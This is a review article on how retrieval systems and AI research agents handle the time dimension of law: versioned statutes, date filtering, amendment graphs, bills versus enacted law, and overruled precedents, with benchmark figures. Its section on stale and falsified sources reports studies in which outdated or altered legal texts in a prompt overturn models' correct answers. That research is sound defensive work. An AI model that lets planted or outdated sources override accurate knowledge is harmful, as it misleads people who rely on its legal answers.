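Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes on the post-cutoff questions from 24% to 63%, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than without it on both types of older case. The ChatGPT and Claude models chose whether to search and what to search for. DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool, so its prompt included snippets from a Google search run for it.

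Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at 30 October 2014. With web search, models' average outcome score was 0.20 to 0.24 higher for facts after that date than for earlier ones. In the other conditions, the difference wasn't statistically significant. They attribute the gap with web search to search engines that favour fresh pages, and so tend to return the current version of a statute whatever year the case concerns.

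An LLM judge assigned these scores, a method that Cymbler and colleagues reject. Prior and colleagues checked the judge by having a legal expert independently grade 192 answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.75 overall and 0.86 for outcomes, but only 0.55 for whether the answer cited the right provisions.

The judge was also given the reference answer, which reduces the risk that it would rely on its own memory of the law. But agreement with the expert was lowest on the pre-amendment questions, where the older version governs, and lower for answers from memory and web search than for the filtered pipelines. That pattern would be expected if the judge had some trouble with outdated law. With only one expert, it's impossible to know how much two lawyers would have disagreed on the same answers.

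### When the date is uncertain

A strict filter has an obvious weakness. If the program extracts the wrong date, it removes the right version and nothing later in the pipeline can bring it back. Nam and colleagues therefore let the date affect the ranking without excluding any version that was already available when the user asked. Their system, TimelyRAG, first collects documents by ordinary search and then reorders them with the score

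Score = (1 − α)·S + α·T

S is the similarity between the question and the document, and T measures how well their dates fit. The weight α rises when the question contains an explicit date. T depends mainly on the distance between the date in the question and the period in which the document's rule was valid:

T = exp(−γ·z)

Here z is that distance, rescaled so that the best-fitting document has 0 and the worst about 1, and γ controls how steeply the score falls. A version valid on the date has a distance of zero.

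Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. A language model invented the questions and the documents, and three other models checked them. The scores below are nDCG for a keyword search, averaged over the four areas. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the results.

| Method | nDCG, top five results |
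|---|---|
| Plain keyword search | 0.209 |
| Date added to the search words | 0.149 |
| Strict date filter, dates extracted by rules | 0.168 |
| GPT-4o-mini reorders the results | 0.195 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 |
| Strict date filter, correct dates supplied | 0.332 |

The strict filter did worse than no filter when rules extracted the dates, but better than every other method when the researchers supplied the correct dates. Its performance therefore depends on accurate dates. Adding the date to the search query made the results worse, which matters for agents because adding a year to a query is the easiest thing for them to try.

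The filter had trouble partly because some questions had no explicit date, and others concerned people whom an exception keeps under an older rule, such as students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation requirements. These exceptions work like transitional provisions. A filter that uses the date the question was asked would remove the rule that governs those students.

Gradual scoring has a serious drawback for statutes, however, because a version that ended shortly before the facts doesn't apply at all. In the tenancy case, the old text ended about seven weeks before the tenant's email. Suppose the worst-fitting document in the results was 20 years away, and γ is 1. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the valid version would have T = 1 and the repealed one T = 0.993. A slightly closer match in wording could then make the repealed version rank first.

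A legal retrieval system could use a strict date filter when the date is clear and ask the user when it isn't. The Korean results are weak evidence of how often either method would succeed on real statutes, because the documents are synthetic and the absolute scores are low even with correct dates.

### Following amendments through a graph

A filter needs a date, but lawyers often identify a version by its place in a sequence, such as the text before a certain amendment. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) proposes solving this with a knowledge graph, a database of linked items, which later papers call SAT-Graph (for "structure-aware temporal"). Much as in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, the graph links each amendment to the versions it ended and those it created. When an amendment changes one article, the graph adds new versions only for that article and the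 chapters and titles that contain it, and reuses everything else.

The way an agent uses the graph matters as much as its contents. An agent that searches it by similarity would lose the benefit of the dates, and one that writes its own database queries might forget a date condition and get a plausible but outdated text. de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, therefore gives the agent a fixed set of functions. To find the opening clause of article 6 of the Brazilian constitution on 20 May 2001, it would make three calls, shown here in simplified form:

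```
resolveItemReference("Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution")
getValidVersions(item, at = 2001-05-20)
getVersionTextUnits(version, language = "pt-BR")
```

The first call interprets ordinary language, so it returns a ranked list of candidates with confidence scores, and the agent can ask the user if none stands out. Later calls always return the same result for the same inputs. A reviewer can check the call log to see which article and which version the agent used.

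To compare article 6 before and after it included housing, the agent would list all the versions, find the earliest one that contains the word "housing", and take that version and the one just before it. A date filter alone can't do this, because the question contains no date.

The functions also separate the dates that a legal question can involve. One looks up versions in force, and another looks up versions that apply. Both accept a second date, the point in time from which to view the law. For example, parliament changed the 2019 tax rate for the largest French companies partway through the year, and an agent could find both rates by asking for the same tax year with two viewing dates.

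Nobody has yet published scores for this design. De Martim presents it as a specification with worked examples and leaves the comparison with ordinary retrieval to future work. For questions with a single stated date, the French results suggest that a plain table of dated versions is enough, and Cymbler and colleagues emphasize that their method needs no graph. The graph should have an advantage on questions about particular amendments, retroactive changes, and rules that are in force but not yet applicable, but the French benchmark does not test these.

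The fixed functions don't protect against errors in the graph either. Amendment 26 is dated 14 February 2000, but it took effect on publication the next day. In de Martim's example, the new version's label has 14 February, while the amendment's description gives 15 February as the start. A program that took the start date from the label would apply the right to housing a day too early.

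## Agents that search for the law themselves

In the French and German tests of date filters, the software always searched and filtered by the date in the question. An agent that runs its own research can get both steps wrong. It has to notice that its memory may be out of date, put the date of the facts into its query, work out which of the pages it finds give the law in force on that date, and choose between pages that disagree.

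### Deciding to search at all

Models often don't search even when they have a tool for it. *LRAS* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with search access on 705 questions from a Chinese legal exam dataset that it had previously answered wrongly. The model searched on only 202 of them (28.7%) and corrected 58. Failing to search was the most common problem, but most answers stayed wrong even after a search.

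Zhou and colleagues then trained small models to search, first on 2,675 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on questions that the models still mostly got wrong. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. An agent trained this way will learn to put dates in its searches only if enough of its training questions have answers that depend on dates, and the method doesn't ensure this.

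Yuan and Wang (2025), in *L-MARS*, describe a system that splits the work among several agents and gives two of them responsibility for dates. One turns the user's question into a structured query that includes a date range, and another checks whether the evidence fits the relevant time. The prompts printed in the paper do much less. The first agent passes the question on unchanged, and the second checks only whether a result contains the relevant legal rule. (These prompts are for US bar exam questions, so the agents may have had fuller instructions for other tasks.)

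Yuan and Wang also wrote 50 multiple-choice questions that depend on US law and regulation from 2024 to 2026. GPT-5.4-mini got 84% right from memory and between 90% and 92% with search, a difference of only three or four questions. In one example, a model without search answered that the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety was still in full effect, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. Because the correct answer is always recent law, an agent that simply took the newest text would do well on this test but could still get older cases wrong.

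### Training an agent to search by date

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, LegalSearch-R1, on dated questions. The agent is a small model with 7 billion parameters that can use a web search, a page reader, and a database of 16 major Chinese statutes. The database holds every version of each statute, with start and end dates for each article.

When the agent queries the database, a second language model extracts any date from the query, and the software filters by that date. The German pipeline instead took the date from the user's question. If the agent leaves the date out of its query, the software has no date to filter by.

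The training questions cover seven tasks, and 2,104 of the 3,584 questions mention a particular year. The agent made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt earned a reward:

R = 1 if the attempt follows the required format and its answer is correct, otherwise R = 0

The agent can learn to include the year in its searches even though no part of this reward refers to dates. When a question depends on an old version of a law, a search without the year often returns the wrong text, and the attempt gets no reward.

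Training then compares each attempt with the whole group of eight:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

A positive A makes the words in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative A makes them less likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, A is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure.

Fan and colleagues add a bonus at each word where the model was unsure what to write:

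A′ = A + min(0.1 × H, |A| / 2)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Huang and colleagues used to study newer-law bias. With H = 1, the bonus is 0.1, so A rises from 1.7 to 1.8 in a successful attempt and from −0.6 to −0.5 in a failed one. The |A| / 2 term caps the bonus so it can never turn a negative A positive.

The idea is that a model planning its search is at first unsure whether to include a year, so a good choice at that point should count for more. But the formula measures only uncertainty, so it also gives extra weight to uncertain words unrelated to planning or dates.

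### Reciting the law of a given year

Fan and colleagues created one of the seven tasks themselves to test whether a model can produce the right version of an article. Law students picked provisions from China's Criminal Law, Criminal Procedure Law and Civil Procedure Law that had changed in meaning or in more than 20% of their characters. The provisions come from 13 amendment versions between 2000 and 2025. In one question, the date is March 2004 and the model must give article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law then in force. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many characters match the official text in the same order, and 100 is a perfect match.

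Existing models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on both older and newer ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge cutoffs, which fits the earlier evidence on what models remember. The exact position of the peak is less certain because the test has 128 recitation questions, about ten per version. The three laws also changed in different years, so the score for a year depends partly on which law changed then.

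### Where LegalSearch-R1 led and where it didn't

The main test has 896 questions, 527 of which mention a year. On it, LegalSearch-R1 wrote 502 queries that included a date. Other search agents, which Fan and colleagues trained from the same base model and on the same legal questions as LegalSearch-R1, each wrote between 97 and 227.

The table compares its scores with those of three other systems. DeepPlanner is the best of the other search agents. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, and LegalDelta, a model trained for legal reasoning, answered from memory.

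| Task | LegalSearch-R1 | DeepPlanner | DeepSeek-V3.2 | LegalDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an article as of a date | 96.7 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| Name the article that applies | 87.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Name the criminal charge | 62.5 | 36.7 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Answer a question of legal knowledge | 50.0 | 39.8 | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| Analyse a case | 46.1 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Advise on a real legal problem | 35.2 | 20.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
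| Predict the prison term | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.3 |
| Average | 55.9 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 48.7 |

LegalSearch-R1 led on three of the seven tasks, and its lead over LegalDelta on criminal charges was two questions. Without the recitation task, its average would be 49.1 against 48.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so nearly all of its advantage over that model comes from recitation. That is still a good result for such a small model. On six professional exams it hadn't trained on, it scored 63.7, well above DeepPlanner's 53.9 but below DeepSeek-V3.2's 66.4.

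The gap in recitation scores mostly reflects the difference between looking a text up and remembering it. The agent could use the law, article number and date given in the question to look up the answer in the database, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had to recite from memory. The agent's score of 96.7 shows that it had learned to run this lookup reliably, which matters for legal work, but it doesn't show that the agent can find the date that decides a case.

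### The statute database or the training?

Fan and colleagues also trained a version of the agent without the statute database. Its average training reward levelled off at 0.469, against 0.561 for the full agent. Recitation is one of seven equally large tasks, so if the database raised the recitation reward by 0.64, that alone would account for the whole difference. The database may therefore have added little on the other six tasks, but Fan and colleagues don't report this version's scores for each task.

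They credit the dated queries entirely to reinforcement learning, since all the search agents share a base model and a system prompt. The number of dated queries rose during training, from about 100 to more than 250. But DeepPlanner was also trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions, using the method that introduced the extra weight on uncertain words, and it wrote fewer than half as many dated queries as LegalSearch-R1. One difference is that LegalSearch-R1 had the statute database, which is described as covering all versions, with "2015 intentional homicide" as a sample query. Reading that description before every question gives an agent a strong hint to include a year. Giving the same database and description to an untrained model, or to DeepSeek-V3.2, would show how much the training adds.

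The paper's worked example also doesn't show which part of the system produced the result. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised will in 2002 and an audio-recorded will in 2004, and both died in 2004. Under the old Inheritance Law, a recording couldn't override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code the latest will takes precedence.

The agent's first web search contained no date, but the results showed that the rule had changed in 2021. It then searched the database for "2004 notarized will" and "2004 audio-recorded will", and correctly applied the old law. In the published log, the database returned two Civil Code articles alongside the Inheritance Law, so the date filter seems to have let them through, although Fan and colleagues credit it with keeping the Civil Code out of the results. The agent still chose the right law, probably because it had learned of the change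 from the web pages.

### Sources that no longer apply

An agent won't always find such a helpful page. Prior and colleagues found that web search tends to favour recent law. An old page can also look as authoritative as a current one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested what happens when a model that already knows the current answer reads an outdated source. It used 317 cases in which an official position had changed, 100 of them in law. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end courts' long-standing deference to federal agencies' reading of statutes.

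In the main test, the researchers added one outdated statement to the prompt and told the model to follow it if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. On the legal questions, this overturned 62% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, 61% of Qwen2.5-72B's, 35% of Llama-3.1-70B's and 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On the medical questions, it overturned 74 of the 83 correct answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

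The instruction to follow the source caused much of the drop in accuracy. On medical questions, the two smaller models lost 30% and 37% of their correct answers when the prompt included the outdated statement, and 66% and 75% when it also told them to follow it. Such instructions are normal in legal RAG because they discourage models from inventing law. Fan and colleagues went further and forbade LegalSearch-R1 to use anything it hadn't found by searching. This protects against outdated memory, but if the search returns only a repealed text, the agent can't use its own knowledge to correct it.

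A second experiment used 50 of the reversals. It kept the old source the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, from a day when the source still applied to a day when it didn't. The score is the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later one, so a model that always switches scores 1 and one that never switches scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
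|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use dates unless someone explains what the dates mean. That seems a little harsh, since the prompt with dates only didn't contain the answer. Someone who reads a rule from 2015 and has to apply it in 2020 can't tell from the two dates whether the rule changed in between. The large models used that information almost perfectly once they had it. A legal search tool should therefore return the end date of each version along with its text.

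Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking by both relevance and recency reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law when the dates were accurate, but by very little when they were missing. They tested only for the current answer. For the wills from 2001 to 2004, the same ranking would move the Civil Code up and the law that governs the case down.

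### Sources that are wrong

A source can also be false from the start. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts in which one act, for example, repeals, corrects or extends the other. The models answered from memory, then with the two real acts, and then with falsified versions. A language model falsified the acts by changing effective dates, scope or the relationship between provisions, so that the text pointed to a wrong answer without stating it.

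| Model | From memory | Real acts | Falsified acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so most models did worse than chance on the falsified acts. On questions about repeals, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 7.1%. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading, but they rarely did.

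Molfetta and colleagues stress that larger models resisted the falsified acts less, probably in part because they read better. Llama-3.1 8B resisted the falsified acts best but also gained least from the real ones. A model that follows a text closely will answer correctly from an accurate text, but it will also be misled if somebody has changed a date. The models also had nothing to compare the text with, whereas an agent could look up the act in the official database. The results are a good reason to have agents do that second lookup, but they provide little evidence of how an agent would handle two sources that conflict.

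### Frontier agents on dated questions

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 as research agents on US law. The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, read pages and store what they found. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions and, if the law might change, specified the date for which the agent should answer. An answer counted only if it met every criterion on the attorneys' list and its citations passed a check.

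Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. Without tools, it got 8.7% fully correct, so search accounted for most of its success. Most answers were partly right, and Opus earned 85% of the available marks on average.

In 66 of the questions, the answer depends on whether a precedent is still valid or on how a legal doctrine developed. The 13 agents got 28.7% of these fully right on average, close to the 27.2% for all questions, so checking validity didn't make research noticeably harder. Because these questions concern case law and the agents were told the date, the result doesn't apply to choosing which version of a statute governs past events.

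The agents did worse on the 116 questions that require them to reconcile several authorities, getting 20.4% fully right compared with 29.9% of the rest. Most of these questions involve several jurisdictions or overlapping areas of law. Searching more didn't help. Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and got only 15.5% of its answers fully right.

In the Thai benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the model writes its own searches but doesn't choose the date, because the software returns only sections that were in force on the day of the court's decision. Of the 33 models on the leaderboard, 27 scored higher with this tool than from memory and six scored lower.

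The researchers also ran 13 open models with the same search tool over current law. Switching the tool to the law in force at the time raised scores by 0.11 points out of 10 on cases with amended law and by 0.47 on cases with repealed law. These gains were about half of those from giving the models the right text. Models that searched often gained the most, and those that rarely searched gained nothing. Even with the correct dates, the search found the sections the court relied on only 48% of the time, compared with 40% when it searched current law.

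## Drafts, rules not yet applicable, and rules suspended or overruled

In most tests of legal dating, a model chooses between an older and a newer version of an enacted rule. An agent that runs its own searches also finds bills, laws that don't apply yet, provisions that a court has blocked, overruled judgments and non-binding official advice. Any of these can read like current law. A date filter catches some of them, but it can't catch bills because they have no start date.

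### Bills and proposals

If someone asks about a change that exists only in a bill, a correct answer gives the law in force and mentions the bill, if at all, as something that may change it. News and commentary often blur the two. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone parts of the EU's AI Act. The postponement became law only in July 2026. An agent that looked for the start date in the meantime could have found these pages:

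- Euronews (2025) reported as fact that the Omnibus had put off the main obligations for companies using "high-risk" AI, for instance to analyse CVs, to December 2027. The words "If the Digital Omnibus is adopted" come only in the next paragraph, so a RAG system that cuts the article into passages could return the claim without the condition. The article also uses the word "bill" for the AI Act, which had been law for more than a year.
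- In CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's explanation of the proposal, the lawyers described it as "final" and its latest possible dates as "now fixed".
- The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) summarises the vote of 16 June 2026, which passed by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. It has the high-risk obligations down as ones that "will apply" from 2 December 2027, although the Council, where the member states' governments vote, hadn't yet approved the text.
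- Lewis Silkin's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act timeline* (2026) handles the problem well. It prints the proposed dates in grey, with a note that they have legal effect only if adopted. But a program that extracts plain text loses the colour, and then only the note separates the proposed dates from the real ones.

A document's formal details are a much better guide than its verbs to whether it is still a draft. Two days after Parliament's vote, the Council of the EU (2026) issued the Omnibus text with blanks for the act's number, its date and the Council's decision. The final act has the number 2026/1744 and a reference to the Official Journal of 24 July 2026. For EU regulations, an agent could treat a text as a draft until it finds an Official Journal reference.

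LexKairos, TALD-Bench, FiscalQA Pro and the German statute questions all use enacted law, so none of them measures whether a model mistakes a draft for a law. Such a test would suit agents that follow legislatures, such as CongressRA, which Loffredo and Yun (2025) built for scholars of the US Congress. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* demonstrates CongressRA by reconstructing a published index of legislative gridlock, and presents it as a proof of concept, not a benchmark.

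Their design advice is to keep exact facts in an ordinary database that the agent can query, and to use similarity search for texts such as news articles. A bill's status is an exact fact, and similarity search is a poor way to find it because a bill and the act it becomes can share nearly every word.

### In force, but in stages

A company can't tell from the phrase "in force" which parts of the AI Act already apply. EUR-Lex gives 12 July 2024 as the publication date and labels the Act "In force", which it has been since 1 August 2024, but Article 113 spread its application over several years. The table compares the dates in the article as first published, reprinted in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2024), with the dates the Omnibus kept or set, taken from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

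| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency and most other rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | (no such rule) | 2 December 2026 |
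| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Act is in force and the first four rows apply, but the high-risk rules don't. A correct answer about an act that takes effect in stages has to address the individual provision. The label "in force" is accurate for the Act as a whole, but a CV-screening company that relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that it is already breaking the law.

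The data behind the label are more useful. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), a page that software compiles from EUR-Lex and other sources, lists one date of entry into force and four dates of application. It marks three of the four as partial and gives the relevant paragraph of article 113 for each. A program could treat several application dates as a signal to check which one covers the provision in question. The page's dates predate the Omnibus, so the program would also have to look for later amendments.

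Official pages don't consistently distinguish entering into force from applying. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says most of the rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act itself did. *Artificial Intelligence*, in which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced the Council's final approval, says the high-risk provisions are "due to enter into force" on the same day. Both mean "apply". A model that has learned the legal distinction will still misread these pages if it takes the words literally.

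### One question on three dates

The Omnibus went through several forms before it became law. According to CMS, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after it confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), slides for a meeting that December, the Commission argued for this flexible mechanism on the grounds that the existing timetable hadn't matched the time implementation needed.

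Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and turned the two latest dates into fixed ones. The Council approved the text on 29 June 2026, the two presidents signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

If a company that makes CV-screening software asks when the high-risk rules start to apply to such systems, the correct answer depends on the day it asks.

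| Day of the question | State of the amendment | Correct start date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Proposed by the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| 10 July 2026 | Signed, but neither published nor in force | 2 August 2026 |
| 5 December 2026 | In force | 2 December 2027 |

On the first two days, a good adviser would add that a postponement was under discussion or about to take effect. On 10 July that addition matters more than the date, since a company that knew only the legally correct answer might spend the remaining three weeks rushing to comply. If the company instead asks "Do we have to comply today?", the answer is no on all three days, so a model could get that question right every time without knowing that the Omnibus exists.

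A model can also give the right date based on the wrong document. A model with access only to the proposal may answer "December 2027" because that was the latest date the proposal allowed. That answer was wrong in December 2025 and has been right since July 2026, without any change in the model. Asking whether the date depends on a Commission decision would expose the difference, because it did only in the proposal.

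Official sources contain two other traps. An earlier copy of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the same title as the current one but gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III rules. The first recital (an introductory paragraph) of the amending regulation describes the AI Act as it stood before the amendment, with all rules applying by 2 August 2027, while the operative part moves the last start date to 2 August 2028. An agent that quoted the recital would be citing a published act that is in force, but giving a date that the same act replaced.

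### When the start date isn't enough

The correct start date alone doesn't determine whether the high-risk rules apply to a particular company, because the Omnibus also rewrote the transitional provisions. The rules cover systems that a company put on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market from the day the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market.

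Suppose a company launches a CV-screening system in March 2027 and sells another copy of the same design in 2029. Both copies stay outside the rules, even though the second is sold more than a year after the rules start. An agent that compared the 2029 sale date with the date in the timeline would get this wrong. If the company substantially redesigns the system in January 2028, however, it has to comply in full.

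Similarly, the duty to mark AI-generated content started on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. In October 2026, a company that had launched an image generator in July didn't yet have to mark its output, while a company that had launched one in September did, and the only difference between the two cases is the launch date.

### Future-law leakage

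Cymbler and colleagues use the term *future-law leakage* for the error a search system makes when it answers a question about the present with a version of a law that has been adopted but isn't yet in force. In mid-2019, for example, the standard corporate tax rate for a small French company was 31%, but parliament had already adopted a 25% rate for 2022. A system that answered 25% at that time would have made this error.

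This error resembles newer-law bias but can have a much simpler cause. A program that selects the version with the latest start date will return the deferred text whenever there is one. Cymbler and colleagues' search index could lead to this error because it includes the last version of each article, which is the future one if the legislature has deferred a change. Their system avoids the error by looking up the version by date afterwards, but anyone who copied the index without that lookup would introduce it.

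In the French data, Légifrance's records have one status code for versions whose entry into force the legislature has deferred and another for "stillborn" versions. As the French label suggests, the legislature changed the stillborn versions before they took effect, and Cymbler and colleagues leave them out of the index. Similarly, the August 2026 start date for the EU's high-risk rules was changed before it arrived.

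The collection by Cymbler and colleagues includes deferred versions with start dates as late as 2031, because recent finance laws postponed some articles. None of the scored questions tests the error, which they leave to a later release. They suggest that the deferred versions could support questions about future states of the law.

Such questions would be useful, but "What will the threshold be in 2031?" rewards a system for finding the deferred text, whereas leakage is finding that text when the question doesn't call for it. A good test would ask about both the present and the 2031 threshold in the same article. A system that ignored deferred versions would get only the present-day question right, and one that always took the last version would get only the 2031 question right.

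At least one yes/no question in LexKairos concerns a date when a law had been adopted but was not yet in force (China's Arbitration Law in July 1995). The scores don't separate such questions from the rest, so they can't show whether models do worse on them.

### Text that a court has blocked

A court can stop officials from enforcing a provision that remains in the official code. A correct answer must then state that the provision exists, that officials may not enforce it, which ruling blocked it, and what applies instead. If the court has only suspended the provision, the answer also needs the date of the latest order, because a higher court may lift the suspension at any time. Some orders protect only the people who sued, so the answer can differ between two companies in the same town.

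The 1996 definition of marriage stayed in the US Code for more than nine years after the Supreme Court struck it down. An agent that checked the code's text and amendment history during that time would have correctly found no change, but it would have needed the judgment to learn that the definition was no longer in force.

The closest existing test is the Korean benchmark by Jung and colleagues, but its prompts describe each constitutional ruling, so it measures only whether a model can work out a ruling's consequences. An agent has the harder task of suspecting that a ruling may exist. Famous cases, like the one on marriage, test this poorly because a model will probably remember them. A better test would use obscure provisions, ideally ones that a court blocked after the model's knowledge cutoff.

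### Overruled precedents

In US law, a court overrules a precedent by declaring that courts should no longer follow it, but the text of the older judgment doesn't change. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tests whether models can recognise from the later judgment that a precedent has been overruled.

They took 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from a list in the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the US Constitution. A pair is on the list only if a majority of the Court explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier case. The models received the full text of the overruling decision, with a median length of 17,607 words, and did three tasks:

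- They named the case or cases that the decision overruled. An answer counted only if it included all of them.
- They confirmed that the later case overruled the earlier one, by answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The correct answer was always "true".
- They answered the same question with the two cases swapped. The correct answer was always "false", since a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.

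GPT-4o graded the first task, and its grades matched a human expert's 98% of the time on a sample of a tenth of the answers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
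| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

The last column is weak evidence of legal understanding, because a model can get a perfect score just by comparing the two years. The results in the middle column are odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73% of the time but confirmed the overruling only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 cases. A model that can find the answer unaided should be able to confirm it, so the confirmation task probably measures willingness to give a definite answer as much as reading. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings.

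Some wrong answers named cases that the decision could not have overruled. Asked what *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that *Garland* doesn't mention. In other answers, models named a case that the opinion discusses but doesn't overrule, or named only one of two overruled cases.

Zhang and colleagues also split the scores on the naming task by the date of the overruling decision:

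| Model | 1810–1881 (17 cases) | 1882–1953 (65 cases) | 1954–2025 (154 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.3 | 53.8 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6 | 24.6 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The paper concludes that all the models are sensitive to a case's era, and suggests that models trained mostly on modern texts struggle with nineteenth-century legal language. The effect is clear for GPT-5 but weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 11 of the 17 oldest cases right and would have got 12 or 13 right at its accuracy on modern cases. Two of the other models scored too low to show a trend.

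Another possible explanation is that models remember modern overrulings from commentary and don't need to read the opinion closely. The prompt always included the opinion, so the scores don't show whether models read it closely or relied on memory. Running the same questions without the opinion would show how much of GPT-5's 82.5% score comes from memory. The models also date from mid-2025, and current ones probably read long opinions better.

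A larger limitation for legal work is that the models were given the overruling decision. A lawyer or an agent usually starts with the old case and needs to know whether it still stands. The text of the old case doesn't show whether it was later overruled, so the agent has to find the later decision first. The benchmark also has no pairs in which the later court criticised or narrowed the earlier case without overruling it. A model that answered "true" whenever a later opinion mentioned an earlier one would score 100% on the confirmation task.

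### Guidance that binds nobody

Authorities also publish guidelines, codes of practice and templates, which can look as official as a regulation. A correct answer presents them as evidence of how an authority reads the law, not as obligations. It also gives the right legal effect for each document, because these effects differ. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* referenced under the AI Act can benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Codes of practice give no such presumption, according to the recitals of the Omnibus, though providers of general-purpose models may rely on codes that have been assessed as adequate.

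The legal effect of guidance can change too. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a formal implementing act, so an agent working from the original AI Act would describe a route to approval that no longer exists. An agent can usually tell a document's legal effect from its type and the article that provides for it, but not from its tone, since a voluntary code can still use "must" throughout.

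FiscalQA Pro has an additional set of 209 questions that combine the tax code, case law and the French tax administration's guidance. The scoring gives credit for citing the right guidance but doesn't check whether the answer presents it as binding, so a model that mistook the guidance for binding law could still get full marks.

### A test that crosses status with date

A benchmark for all these states could ask the same question on several dates, chosen so that the right answer changes. The model would receive the date, pick the rule's standing from a fixed list, and decide whether the rule applies to the facts. A short program could grade both answers without an LLM judge. Scoring them separately would show whether a model mixes up "in force" and "applicable" or lacks information about the rule's history.

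The items below could start such a test. Each is there to defeat a particular shortcut.

| Question | Date given | Correct answer | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
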